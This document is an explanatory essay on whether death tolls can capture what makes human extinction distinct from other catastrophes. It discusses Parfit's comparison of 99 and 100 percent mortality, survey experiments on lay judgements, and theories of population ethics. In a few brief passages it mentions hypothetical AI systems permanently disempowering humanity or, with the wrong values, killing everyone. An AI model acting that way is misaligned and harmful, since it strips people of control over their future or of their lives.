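# Whether casualty counts can distinguish mass-casualty disasters from existential catastrophe

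## Casualty scales and the meaning of existential catastrophe

A casualty count measures an event's severity by the number of people it kills. Historians and disaster agencies rank wars, earthquakes and epidemics this way, and some laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) now use a number of deaths to define catastrophic harm. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Philosophers and risk researchers disagree about whether a casualty count can capture what is distinctive about such an event, or whether it makes the end of humanity look like a slightly larger version of a very deadly war. The disagreement matters in practice because rules based on death counts affect which dangers get attention and how much risk of each a society tolerates.

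### Deaths on a single line

From about 1940, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson collected data on killings by deliberate human act between roughly 1820 and 1950, from single murders to the world wars, and placed them all on one scale based on the number of deaths. Brian Hayes describes the method in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002). Each event's magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, so one step up means ten times as many dead. A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, and a terror campaign that kills 100 people has magnitude 2. A war that kills a million has magnitude 6, and only the two world wars reach 7.

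Richardson knew that many people see a large moral difference between murder and war, and put the two together partly to provoke. A count of deaths leaves out motive, blame and lawfulness, but it allows comparison between events that have little else in common. The world wars caused about 36 million deaths, some 60 percent of all the deaths in Richardson's data. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) extends the comparison to earthquakes, storms and accidents. For the largest events, the probability of a death toll of size x falls off roughly as x^−ν, with ν between 1.5 and 1.8 for both conflicts and natural disasters. Events at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about three to six times as rare, so the few worst events account for a large share of expected deaths. This gives even someone who cares only about the number of lives lost a reason to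 worry about the largest disasters.

A casualty count needs a rule for which deaths to attribute to which event. Richardson left out deaths from the famine and disease that come with war because their causes are too hard to disentangle. For a nuclear war, that choice could matter more than any other. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States if smoke dims the sun and crops fail. Another modelling team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. A count meant to capture the whole harm has to include the people who starve.

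### The last one percent

The world's current population sets the top of Richardson's scale. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) reproduces the United Nations projection of 8,300,678,395 people, or about 8.3 billion, on 1 July 2026. With that figure, a factory explosion, a pandemic and the death of everyone fall on the scale as follows. The events are invented, with round numbers to make the steps easy to see.

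| Event | Deaths | Share of humanity | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory explosion | 83 | 0.000001% | 1.919 |
| Severe pandemic | 83 million | 1% | 7.919 |
| Disaster that kills one person in ten | 830 million | 10% | 8.919 |
| Disaster that kills 99 in 100 | 8.217 billion | 99% | 9.915 |
| Death of everyone | 8.3 billion | 100% | 9.919 |

On a linear scale, the step from 99 to 100 percent of the world's population killed is 83 million deaths, the same length as the step from 0 to 1 percent. On a logarithmic scale, it is log10(1/0.99), or about 0.004 of an order of magnitude. The same number of deaths covers much more of the logarithmic scale when the toll is lower. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimates of the 1918 influenza toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million, a gap of just under 83 million that spans about three quarters of an order of magnitude.

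Neither scale is faulty, but neither marks the point at which no survivors remain. The linear scale gives each death the same weight wherever it falls in the count, which many people would regard as the purpose of counting. The logarithmic scale measures ratios, and 8.3 billion deaths is only about 1.01 times 8.217 billion.

The step is also much smaller than the errors in the estimates. Richardson chose logarithms in large part because records of wars are so poor. Historians can usually estimate a war's magnitude to within half a unit, which is more than a hundred times the width of the last step. An event with an estimated magnitude of 9.919, give or take 0.5, might have killed 2.6 billion people or all of them. Even the number of people alive is uncertain by about as much as the step. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projection of 8.2 billion for July 2026,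 about 100 million below the UN figure. After the event, it would be clear without statistics whether anyone had survived, but planning depends on forecasts, and no forecast of deaths from a future war or pandemic comes near a resolution of 1 percent.

The death toll that would mean extinction also changes with the size of the population, so a toll shows extinction only if the starting population is known. Hayes closed the American Scientist essay by remarking that after a war of magnitude 9.8 no one would say anything at all. That was about right in 2002, since magnitude 9.8 is 6.3 billion deaths, but the same toll today would leave 2 billion people alive. The United Nations' *Our growing population* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A disaster then that killed 8.3 billion people, as many as are now living, would also leave 2 billion survivors.

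### Global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the term has no single precise definition. Several proposed definitions use a casualty threshold, meaning a minimum number of deaths. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes reports on such risks, uses 10 percent of the world's population, now 830 million people, or 83 times as many deaths. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1 and 5 percent of humanity, meets the first definition but not the second.

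*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "global decimation" when at least 10 percent of the population dies and critical systems such as food supply break down, and "global catastrophe" when the loss reaches 25 percent. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are partly arbitrary. The 10 percent threshold is meant to represent a loss with some precedent, and the 25 percent threshold an unprecedented one.

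Other definitions consider more than the death toll. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) also set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 10 percent of people, but they count everyone affected, not only those killed, and add that humanity can eventually recover. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy dropped the number and defined global catastrophic risks as those that could worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory. Recovery and trajectory both concern what happens after the deaths. A disaster is a recoverable catastrophe if humanity can regain its numbers, civilisation and prospects, however many people die.

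Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. The survival of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species also doesn't matter in itself. If human descendants evolved into something else, or if artificial minds with the intelligence and sentience that made humans special took over, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Extinction in the sense that matters is the premature end of humanity, with no survivors or successors who carry on what mattered about it. A casualty count could therefore reach 100 percent of human beings without extinction in this sense, if worthy successors lived on.

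Existential catastrophe is the wider term, and Greaves compares its two standard definitions. Bostrom's, from 2013, covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, where such life continues, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's, from *The Precipice* (2020), is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for Bostrom's longer phrase. "Potential" is hard to define precisely, and Greaves ends up closer to a definition in terms of expected value. In plain terms, an existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

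Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Greaves gives three cases in which people survive. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic reduces humanity to a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most future people live badly under it. In the third, extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. Like extinction, each case involves a huge loss spread over the whole future, most of it long after the event. The event itself may kill very many people, as in the first case, or few.

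For AI, Grey and Segerie list extinction, a totalitarian regime that no one can remove, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced systems. Permanent disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. It is an existential catastrophe if the future that follows is far worse than the one humanity could have had. Most writers on the subject expect that it would be, though this does not follow from the definition, since the systems in control could conceivably treat humanity well.

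Catastrophes that humanity survives count as existential only if the damage is permanent. A world dictatorship that rebels overthrew after twenty years would have been a recoverable catastrophe, even if it had killed a billion people.

Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition of existential risk deeply ambiguous, because nobody can apply it without first specifying humanity's long-term values, and they base their own research agenda on extinction and percentages of mortality instead. Their objection is reasonable, since demographers can estimate a death toll within a few years of a disaster, whereas, as Greaves observes, people living under a new world dictatorship could never be certain that it was permanent. Still, someone who learned that 25 percent of humanity had died would know a lot about the scale of the disaster but very little about whether civilisation would recover.

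### Three jobs for a number of deaths

People may write a number of deaths into a rule for any of three purposes, and a number that suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another.

One purpose of a casualty threshold is to decide what a rule covers. For example, a law might apply only to AI systems that could contribute to 50 deaths in a single incident, and make no distinctions above that number. This works for very deadly events. A disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone are both covered, so it hardly matters that their casualty counts are so close. But a permanent seizure of world power in which nobody died would fall below the threshold, and below the factory explosion.

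Death counts can also rank the harms that a rule covers, so that money and attention go to the worst of them. When resources are scarce, the order alone is not enough, because a government that can reduce the chance of only one of two disasters needs to know how much worse one is than the other. A death count ranks extinction above a disaster that kills 99 percent of people, which is the right order on most views. Derek Parfit raised the question of whether it also shows correctly how much worse extinction is when he compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone.

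Casualty counts can also help set a risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept, but a number of deaths is not enough by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades AI companies' safety policies, treats the severity of a harm and the tolerance for it separately. One policy described severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It scored 0 percent on the study's test for a fully quantitative risk tolerance because it attached no probabilities to specific risks.

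Suppose a regulator sets the missing probabilities by holding expected deaths constant at 83 a year for each kind of disaster. The highest acceptable annual chance is then one in a million for a pandemic that kills 83 million people, one in 99 million for a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one in 100 million for a disaster that kills everyone. The safety standard for extinction is only 1 percent stricter than the standard for near-extinction. Anyone who judges how bad a disaster is solely by its deaths should find this result correct, but it will look absurd to anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the loss of 99 percent of humanity.

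The question is which of these purposes a death count can still serve when existential catastrophes are among the possibilities. It may fail at one and still be useful for others. For example, fifty deaths could be a sensible threshold for requiring an accident report, but be no help in deciding what risk of extinction to accept.

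## Parfit's comparison of 99 and 100 percent mortality

Almost everyone agrees that a war that kills 99 percent of humanity would be worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone would be worse still. Casualty counts rank the outcomes the same way, but judged by deaths alone, the step from peace to 99 percent mortality is 99 times as bad as the step from 99 to 100 percent. The British philosopher Derek Parfit believed that the second step was much worse than the first.

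### The argument in *Reasons and Persons*

At the end of the main text of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) claimed that the destruction of humanity would be much worse than most people think. He asked readers to compare three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. He assumed that the second is worse than the first and the third worse than the second, and asked which of these two differences is greater. He predicted that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

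Parfit's argument starts from the facts that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity does not destroy itself, civilised history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Parfit compared this whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The comparison is accurate, since if civilisation is 5,000 years old and lasts another billion years, less than half a second of its day has passed.

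The argument also assumes, though Parfit did not say so, that the survivors of the 99 percent war would rebuild. That war leaves the rest of history more or less intact only if they do, and only then is the difference between the wars the difference between the tiny fraction and everything that would have followed it. One percent of humanity is about 83 million people today, but even that many might fail to rebuild, and that possibility changes the comparison. The rest of this section treats their recovery as certain to show the argument in its simplest form.

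These facts bear on how bad extinction would be only if something in the long future is worth having. Parfit named two groups who would say that it is, for very different reasons. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, and extinction would vastly reduce the happiness that could have existed. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that the destruction of humanity would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. They consider extinction terrible because the highest achievements of these kinds would have come in future centuries.

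The argument depends on different assumptions about the future for each group. For a utilitarian, the future must be long and populous, and the lives in it must contain more happiness than suffering. If so, losing a future twice as long is roughly twice as bad. Someone who prizes the ideal goods could accept the argument even if humanity had only a few more centuries, provided that the best work was still to come. That is a guess, and it is more plausible for some of these goods than for others. A reader might think that nobody will write better music than Bach's but still expect great advances in medicine or physics. Parfit expected the most progress in non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

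Parfit had reason to appeal to two groups, since he had no theory of his own. A few pages earlier, he admitted that he had failed to find a principle he called Theory X, which was meant to explain our obligations to people whose existence depends on what we choose. It also had to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Simply adding up happiness leads to that conclusion. So Parfit could not derive his view of extinction from a principle he fully accepted, but he could say that people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics would share that view.

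The agreement is limited, however, because both groups count the absence of future goods as a loss even though nobody would be left to suffer it. Some moral theories do not count such a loss, and on those theories the argument fails at its first step.

### Counting the people who would never live

Parfit did not estimate how many people the future might hold, but the astronomer Carl Sagan did in a *Foreign Affairs* article published in the winter of 1983–84, shortly after Parfit had sent his book to the printer. Sagan (1983) discussed new calculations suggesting that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could leave much of the world cold and dark. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for such a war. Forty biologists assessed the new results and concluded that they could not rule out the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

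Sagan objected when some people responded to these findings by arguing that several hundred million deaths and the death of every person on Earth differed by only one order of magnitude. They were right about the number of deaths. The world had a little under 5 billion people, so a war that killed everyone would have been about ten times as deadly as one that killed 500 million, or one unit higher on Richardson's scale. But Sagan wrote that looking only at those who die in the war "conceals its full impact". If he had to express extinction as a number, he would include the people in future generations who would never be born.

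Sagan's estimate assumes that the population stays constant, that an average life lasts about 100 years, and that humanity survives for ten million years, which he gave as a typical period for a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes, and 100,000 successive populations of 5 billion come to 500 trillion people. That is a million times 500 million, so Sagan concluded that the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for the smaller nuclear wars. He also listed other measures of the loss, including culture and science, which are close to Parfit's ideal goods, and the significance of the lives of all our ancestors who contributed to the future of their descendants.

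Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate from 2013 is larger. He put humanity's potential at 10^16 lives of normal length or more, which is at least ten thousand trillion (quoted in Schubert, Caviola and Faber 2019, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*). That is 20 times Sagan's figure and about 1.2 million times the number of people now alive. A population of only one billion, each living a century, would reach that total in Parfit's billion years. Bostrom added that these lives could be considerably better than the average life today, and his less conservative estimates are higher.

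These counts of possible lives depend heavily on their assumptions. Applying Sagan's method to today's 8.3 billion people and Parfit's billion years gives 8.3 × 10^16, about 166 times Sagan's published figure. Humanity may also die out long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so none of the three is a forecast.

Monetary estimates can be very hard to reconcile with such numbers. In a paper on the badness of extinction, Matthew Rendall cites the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of human extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. That is about $94,000 for each of the 6.4 billion people then alive, or about $1.20 for each of Sagan's 500 trillion future people.

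### How valuable the future has to be

Parfit's claim does not need numbers anywhere near as large as these. Let N be the present population, 8.3 billion, and let F be the value of the future: what would be lost if humanity ended now, beyond the deaths of people now alive, measured in present lives. If recovery is certain and complete, the 99 percent war costs 0.99N and none of F. Going from that war to extinction costs the remaining 0.01N and all of F. Extinction is therefore the greater step when

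0.01N + F > 0.99N, or F > 0.98N.

With N at 8.3 billion, the break-even value of F is about 8.1 billion lives. Anyone who thinks the whole future of humanity is worth more than that should agree with Parfit rather than with the majority he predicted.

On Sagan's assumptions of a constant population and lives of 100 years, each century brings one more full population, so humanity would need to survive only 98 more years, not the full billion, to reach the break-even value. If, much more pessimistically, humanity had only an even chance of surviving each century, the expected number of further centuries would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one. The expected number of future lives would then be 8.3 billion, which still slightly exceeds the break-even value if a future life counts as much as a present one.

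Many people would give a future life less weight than a present one, perhaps because they think it is much worse for a living person to die than for a possible person never to be born. They can still agree with Parfit that extinction is the greater step if that weight is above the break-even value. This value is about 1/1,200,000 of a present life if there would be 10^16 future lives, and about 1/61,000 with Sagan's 500 trillion. A reader who discounts future lives by a factor of a thousand, or ten thousand, still reaches Parfit's conclusion on either estimate, but one who gives them no weight does not, however many there would be.

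Parfit's argument is weaker for people who care mainly about the ideal goods than his brief treatment suggests. They cannot calculate F by multiplying, as utilitarians can, so they have the harder task of judging directly whether losing all future science, art and moral progress would be worse than the deaths of 8.1 billion people. Some would say yes, but that is a strong claim about the value of the arts and sciences, and Parfit did not discuss how these people would weigh achievements against lives.

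The break-even value depends on how deadly the smaller disaster is. If it kills a share m of humanity, extinction is the greater step when F > (2m − 1)N. For a disaster that kills 80 percent, the future must be worth more than 5.0 billion lives. If the disaster kills half of humanity, any positive value is enough. The required value never exceeds the present population, even as m approaches 100 percent.

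In practice, recovery would take time, and the calculation above leaves out the lives that the delay would prevent. Suppose that recovery took 10,000 years, that almost nobody lived in the meantime, and that the future otherwise matched Bostrom's conservative estimate of a billion people alive at a time for a billion years. Without the war, those 10,000 years would have held 100 billion lives, about 12 times as many as the war killed. The step to extinction would still be some 92,000 times greater than the step from peace to the war. But for anyone who counts future lives, a casualty count can leave out most of the harm even in a recoverable catastrophe.

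Killing the last 1 percent of people does more damage because no one else is left, not because they are worth more than the other 99 percent. Any group of 83 million with similar chances of rebuilding could have been the survivors, and killing them would have caused the same loss. Similarly, burning a copy of a book destroys the same amount of paper however many other copies exist, but if it is the last copy, nobody can ever read the book again. Giving every death the same weight is a mistake only if something besides those people is lost when the last of them die.

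The timing of deaths matters for a similar reason. Everyone now alive will die within about 120 years even without a disaster, so extinction would not change the total number of deaths among them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risk of extinction affects people's patience, points out that humanity survives because its members die at different times, with new people arriving before the old ones have gone. It describes extinction as intuitively a greater loss than all the individual deaths combined, since human history and heritage would also be lost, along with a potentially glorious future.

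Suppose one government could prevent a war that would kill 99 percent of humanity, another could build shelters that would save 83 million people from a war that would otherwise kill everyone, and both were certain to succeed. The first would save 99 times as many people now alive, but if Parfit is right, the second would prevent the greater loss. Many people would find this very hard to accept, especially if they pictured the victims.

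### Testing the prediction about most people

Parfit's prediction about what most people believe went untested for 35 years, until Schubert, Caviola and Faber, psychologists at Oxford, checked it in a series of online experiments. They first asked 183 people in the United States whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said yes. They then tested whether people think extinction is *uniquely* bad, meaning that the step from a near-extinction disaster to extinction is worse than the step from no disaster to near-extinction.

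The researchers recruited 1,251 people in Britain and randomly divided them into five groups. The control group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 percent. As expected, most people (83 percent) ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked only these people which difference was greater in terms of badness, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. In an early version of the experiment, which Schubert (2018) presented at a conference, 90 percent gave the expected ranking.

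The wording differs from Parfit's in three ways. The researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the smaller death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. At 99 percent, going from no catastrophe to near-extinction involves 99 times as many deaths as going from near-extinction to extinction, but at 80 percent it involves only four times as many. Someone who judged by the number of deaths would therefore have less reason to reject Parfit's view in the experiment than in the book. With the original 99 percent, people might also have doubted that the survivors could recover, which would have made near-extinction seem closer to extinction. Both considerations suggest that even fewer participants would have agreed with Parfit about his own example,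 though the researchers did not test this.

The other four groups saw altered versions, each designed to test an explanation of the result. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. The researchers expected participants to dwell less on the victims' suffering, and chose zebras because their extinction would have little effect on humans. In another, the catastrophes made 80 or 100 percent of people sterile but killed nobody. A third version kept the original outcomes but added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. The last version described a utopia in which humanity, if anyone survived, would eventually return to its original size and live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way.

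The researchers then repeated the full experiment with 855 people in the United States. They also ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
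|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

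Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad. In the control version, fewer than one in four members of the British and US samples did. The Oxford students seem closer to his own view that it is, but the percentages count only participants who gave the expected ranking, and fewer of the students did so. As a share of everyone who saw the control version, those who found extinction uniquely bad made up 19 percent in Britain, 16 percent in the United States and 24 percent among the students.

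The other versions help to explain the low figures. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the death and suffering that a catastrophe causes at once, and by that standard near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction. The zebra results fit this explanation in both countries, but the sterilisation results are less clear. The British share doubled, while the US share rose only from 19 to 29 percent, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.059). The US result is still weak support for the explanation, because the share moved in the same direction.

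Sterilisation is also the version for which a casualty count is least useful. Sterilisation itself kills nobody, so the death toll is zero whether it affects no one, 80 percent of people or everyone. Yet 83 percent of British participants and 92 percent of US participants ranked universal sterility as the worst of the three outcomes. They must have been considering some loss other than deaths, though it may have been the grief of people who could not have children rather than the end of humanity.

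The reminder about long-term consequences comes closest to Parfit's own argument. It includes the premises that recovery is possible and that the future could be long, but lets participants decide what that future is worth. With this reminder, the share who agreed with Parfit roughly doubled in both countries, to half of the British participants and two in five of the US ones. The utopia version guarantees recovery, makes the future extremely good, and mentions that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Because it changes all of these at once, it cannot show whether participants responded to the happiness of future people or to something more like the ideal goods.

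Participants may also have inferred from the wording of both versions which answer the researchers wanted. Someone who reads a reminder, partly in bold type, to consider the long-term consequences might reasonably suppose that these should decide the matter. But leaving them out could also influence the answers, since participants who are told only the share of people killed may focus on that. In a blog post about the study, Schubert describes lay judgements on the subject as possibly quite unstable. This may be because the questions are hard and most people have not thought much about them.

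### Surveys since then, and the moral question

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 percent of those asked said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and between 21 and 27 percent said that it would be neither good nor bad. The researchers did not repeat Parfit's comparison, and they leave the comparison with disasters short of extinction to future work. When they asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons that participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first of these is close to the ideal goods, so people can evidently see a loss beyond the deaths when a survey mentions it.

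They do not necessarily give that loss much weight when setting priorities. In one of the studies by Coleman and colleagues, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, US participants ranked it sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a third, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which was meant to make the scale of extinction vivid. Their median answer for how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the top priority was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among those who had not read about the city. But they gave it no higher priority over the other issues than before.

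*Responsibility to future generations*, which draws on four surveys in 34 countries, finds that people are concerned for the welfare of future generations, even if the present one must make some sacrifices. People can have this concern and still reject Parfit's view. A parent who wants a stable climate for their great-grandchildren is thinking of people who will exist, and may never have considered whether it would be a loss if there were no great-grandchildren at all. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint of the scale.

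Most of these experiments used paid volunteers from online panels. ORI plans nationally representative surveys on extinction and other global catastrophes, which may provide better data on the general public. The surveys are part of *The End of the World*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until April 2028.

Even a perfect survey would not settle the moral question. In the experiments, people's first answers followed the death toll, and many people changed their answers when someone mentioned the future. If they had simply forgotten something they considered important, that would be a reason to distrust their first answers. Schubert and colleagues lean towards this reading. They note that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggest that others might come to agree if they thought about it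 more carefully. But reflective people can share a mistake, and the correlation could have other causes. The near-unanimous agreement among people devoted to reducing existential risk is even weaker evidence, since those who already found extinction uniquely bad had a special reason to take up that cause.

The method is also limited because participants said only which difference was greater, not by how much. The results therefore do not distinguish someone who thinks the loss of the last 20 percent is slightly worse than the loss of the first 80 percent from someone who thinks it is a million times worse. That distinction is central to deciding how much risk of each catastrophe to accept.

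In the utopia version, participants read that humanity would recover completely and that the future would be long and wonderful, yet 23 percent of the British sample and 33 percent of the US sample still judged the deaths of the first 80 percent to be the greater step. Some may have read carelessly. Others may believe that people who will never exist lose nothing by it, in which case more facts about the future would not change their minds.

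## Moral theories on what extinction adds to the deaths

Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything, and much of their disagreement about extinction follows from that. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides the positions into three families and applies them to a scenario in which an AI with the wrong values kills everyone. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as what people suffer while it happens. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is an extra loss. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement, even if the events that led to it were terrible.

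Suppose, as before, that the survivors of any smaller disaster are certain to recover. Raising mortality from 99 to 100 percent then adds 83 million deaths, and the families of moral theories differ on whether it changes anything else.

### Adding up lives

On the total view, an outcome is better if the sum of well-being across all lives ever lived is greater. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that on this view an extra life worth living always improves the outcome, by the same amount no matter how many people already exist. The loss at the last step is therefore 83 million lives plus all of F. If F is 500 trillion lives, as Sagan's assumptions imply, the deaths make up about one part in six million of the loss.

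But the total view attaches no special importance to the survival of the species. In his 1983 essay *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan compared the choice between extinction and survival on Earth with the choice between living only on Earth and also settling a second planet. Settling the planet would roughly double the number of future people without changing the quality of their lives. About the same number of future lives depends on each choice, so if only those lives mattered, failing to settle the planet would be as bad as extinction. McMahan thought extinction was clearly far worse and concluded that something else must matter too. A supporter of the total view could accept that the two are equally bad and reject the intuition, since hardly anyone can feel the difference between one enormous number and twice that number.

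A more famous objection to the total view is that it leads to the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit wanted Theory X to avoid. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have twice as much, so the total view prefers the second population even though its members' lives are barely worth living. If the total view is right, F could be huge even for a future that few people would want to save. Some philosophers dismiss the example because nobody will ever face such a choice. Parfit replied that only a shortage of resources makes the choice impossible, and that we can imagine it well enough for it to be a fair test of a principle.

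Some views keep most of the total view and avoid the conclusion, but they change F. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's well-being before adding it to the total. If the critical level is 10, a life at 30 adds 20 to the total, and a life at 5 takes away 5 even though the person living it is glad to be alive. F is then smaller, and it becomes negative if most future lives fall below the critical level. Mogensen suspects that most animals' lives would fall below it, as would the lives of digital minds that someone copies to do one task and deletes an hour later.

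Another proposal gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding and one for simple pleasures. It compares the totals of simple pleasures only when the totals of higher goods are equal, so no number of lives that contain only simple pleasures can outweigh one that contains higher goods. A drawback is that the slightest amount of a higher good also outweighs any amount of ordinary pleasure or mild misery.

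Averaging well-being instead of adding it also avoids the repugnant conclusion. On this view, extinction is bad only if future people would have had better lives than the average of everyone else who ever lives. Mogensen thinks that average could well be negative if it includes wild animals. Adding people with miserable lives would then raise the average, as long as they were even slightly less miserable than it. Parfit considered a world in which tyrants torment nearly everyone and would torment the next generation a little less. The average view implies that it would be better to have these children, and most specialists regard that implication as a decisive objection.

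### Discounting future lives

Someone could accept the total view and still deny that F is large by giving later lives less weight. Many economists discount future benefits and harms at a fixed annual rate, often 5 percent. A constant population of 8.3 billion in which each person lives 100 years has 83 million births a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, all future lives together count as much as 1.66 billion present lives (83 million divided by 0.05). This is far below the break-even value of 8.1 billion, so the 99 percent war would be the greater step. Any rate above about 1 percent has the same effect.

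Parfit found this kind of discounting outrageous. He wrote that at a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. His figure is slightly wrong, though his objection does not depend on it. With annual compounding, one death next year equals about 285 million deaths in 400 years, and it takes about 426 years to reach a billion.

He argued that people who discount for time usually have some other reason in mind, and should state it instead. Distant effects are often less certain, but their probability doesn't fall by the same percentage every year, so the discount should follow the probability. Money that arrives early can earn interest, but nobody can invest the enjoyment of a beautiful valley, or a life. Future people may be richer, so that an extra pound does them less good, but this gives no reason to discount harms to them if they turn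 out to be poorer. It may also be unfair to demand great sacrifices from the present generation. That would justify limiting those sacrifices, but it wouldn't make later deaths matter less.

Uncertainty is the best of these reasons in the case of extinction. A 1 percent chance each year of dying out from some other cause would lower F to about the break-even value. But that adds up to a 63 percent chance per century, which is a very pessimistic forecast. It needs evidence, and a discount rate taken from financial markets doesn't provide any.

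### Views that count only people who exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. Parfit described a couple who could have a happy child and who expect that doing so would be neither better nor worse for themselves, and no worse overall for anyone else. Many people believe the couple have no moral reason to have the child. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. If the absence of one happy child is no loss, it is hard to see why the absence of 500 trillion future people would be a loss.

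Extinction is then little worse than 8.3 billion deaths, and the step from 99 percent dead to extinction is little worse than 83 million. That step might even be less bad than 83 million deaths would usually be, because the survivors of a 99 percent war would have lost almost everyone they knew and would face years of hunger. Extinction would still be important, because it would be by far the deadliest event in history. In a 2026 argument about superintelligent AI, Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist.

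The main difficulty for these views is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Who exists depends on exactly when each child is conceived. McMahan imagined a policy that would benefit people slightly now and greatly lower the quality of life later, though later lives would still be worth living. The policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it. The policy is therefore worse for no one, yet it seems plainly wrong.

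The problem also affects recoverable catastrophes. The great-grandchildren of a war's survivors would not have been born without the war, so if their lives were worth living, a strict person-affecting view would not count their poverty as a harm of the war. Nor would even ten thousand years of hardship add to the casualty count. For simple cases, Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle handles McMahan's policy as long as the policy doesn't affect the size of the population. But it doesn't apply to extinction, which is a choice between many future people and none.

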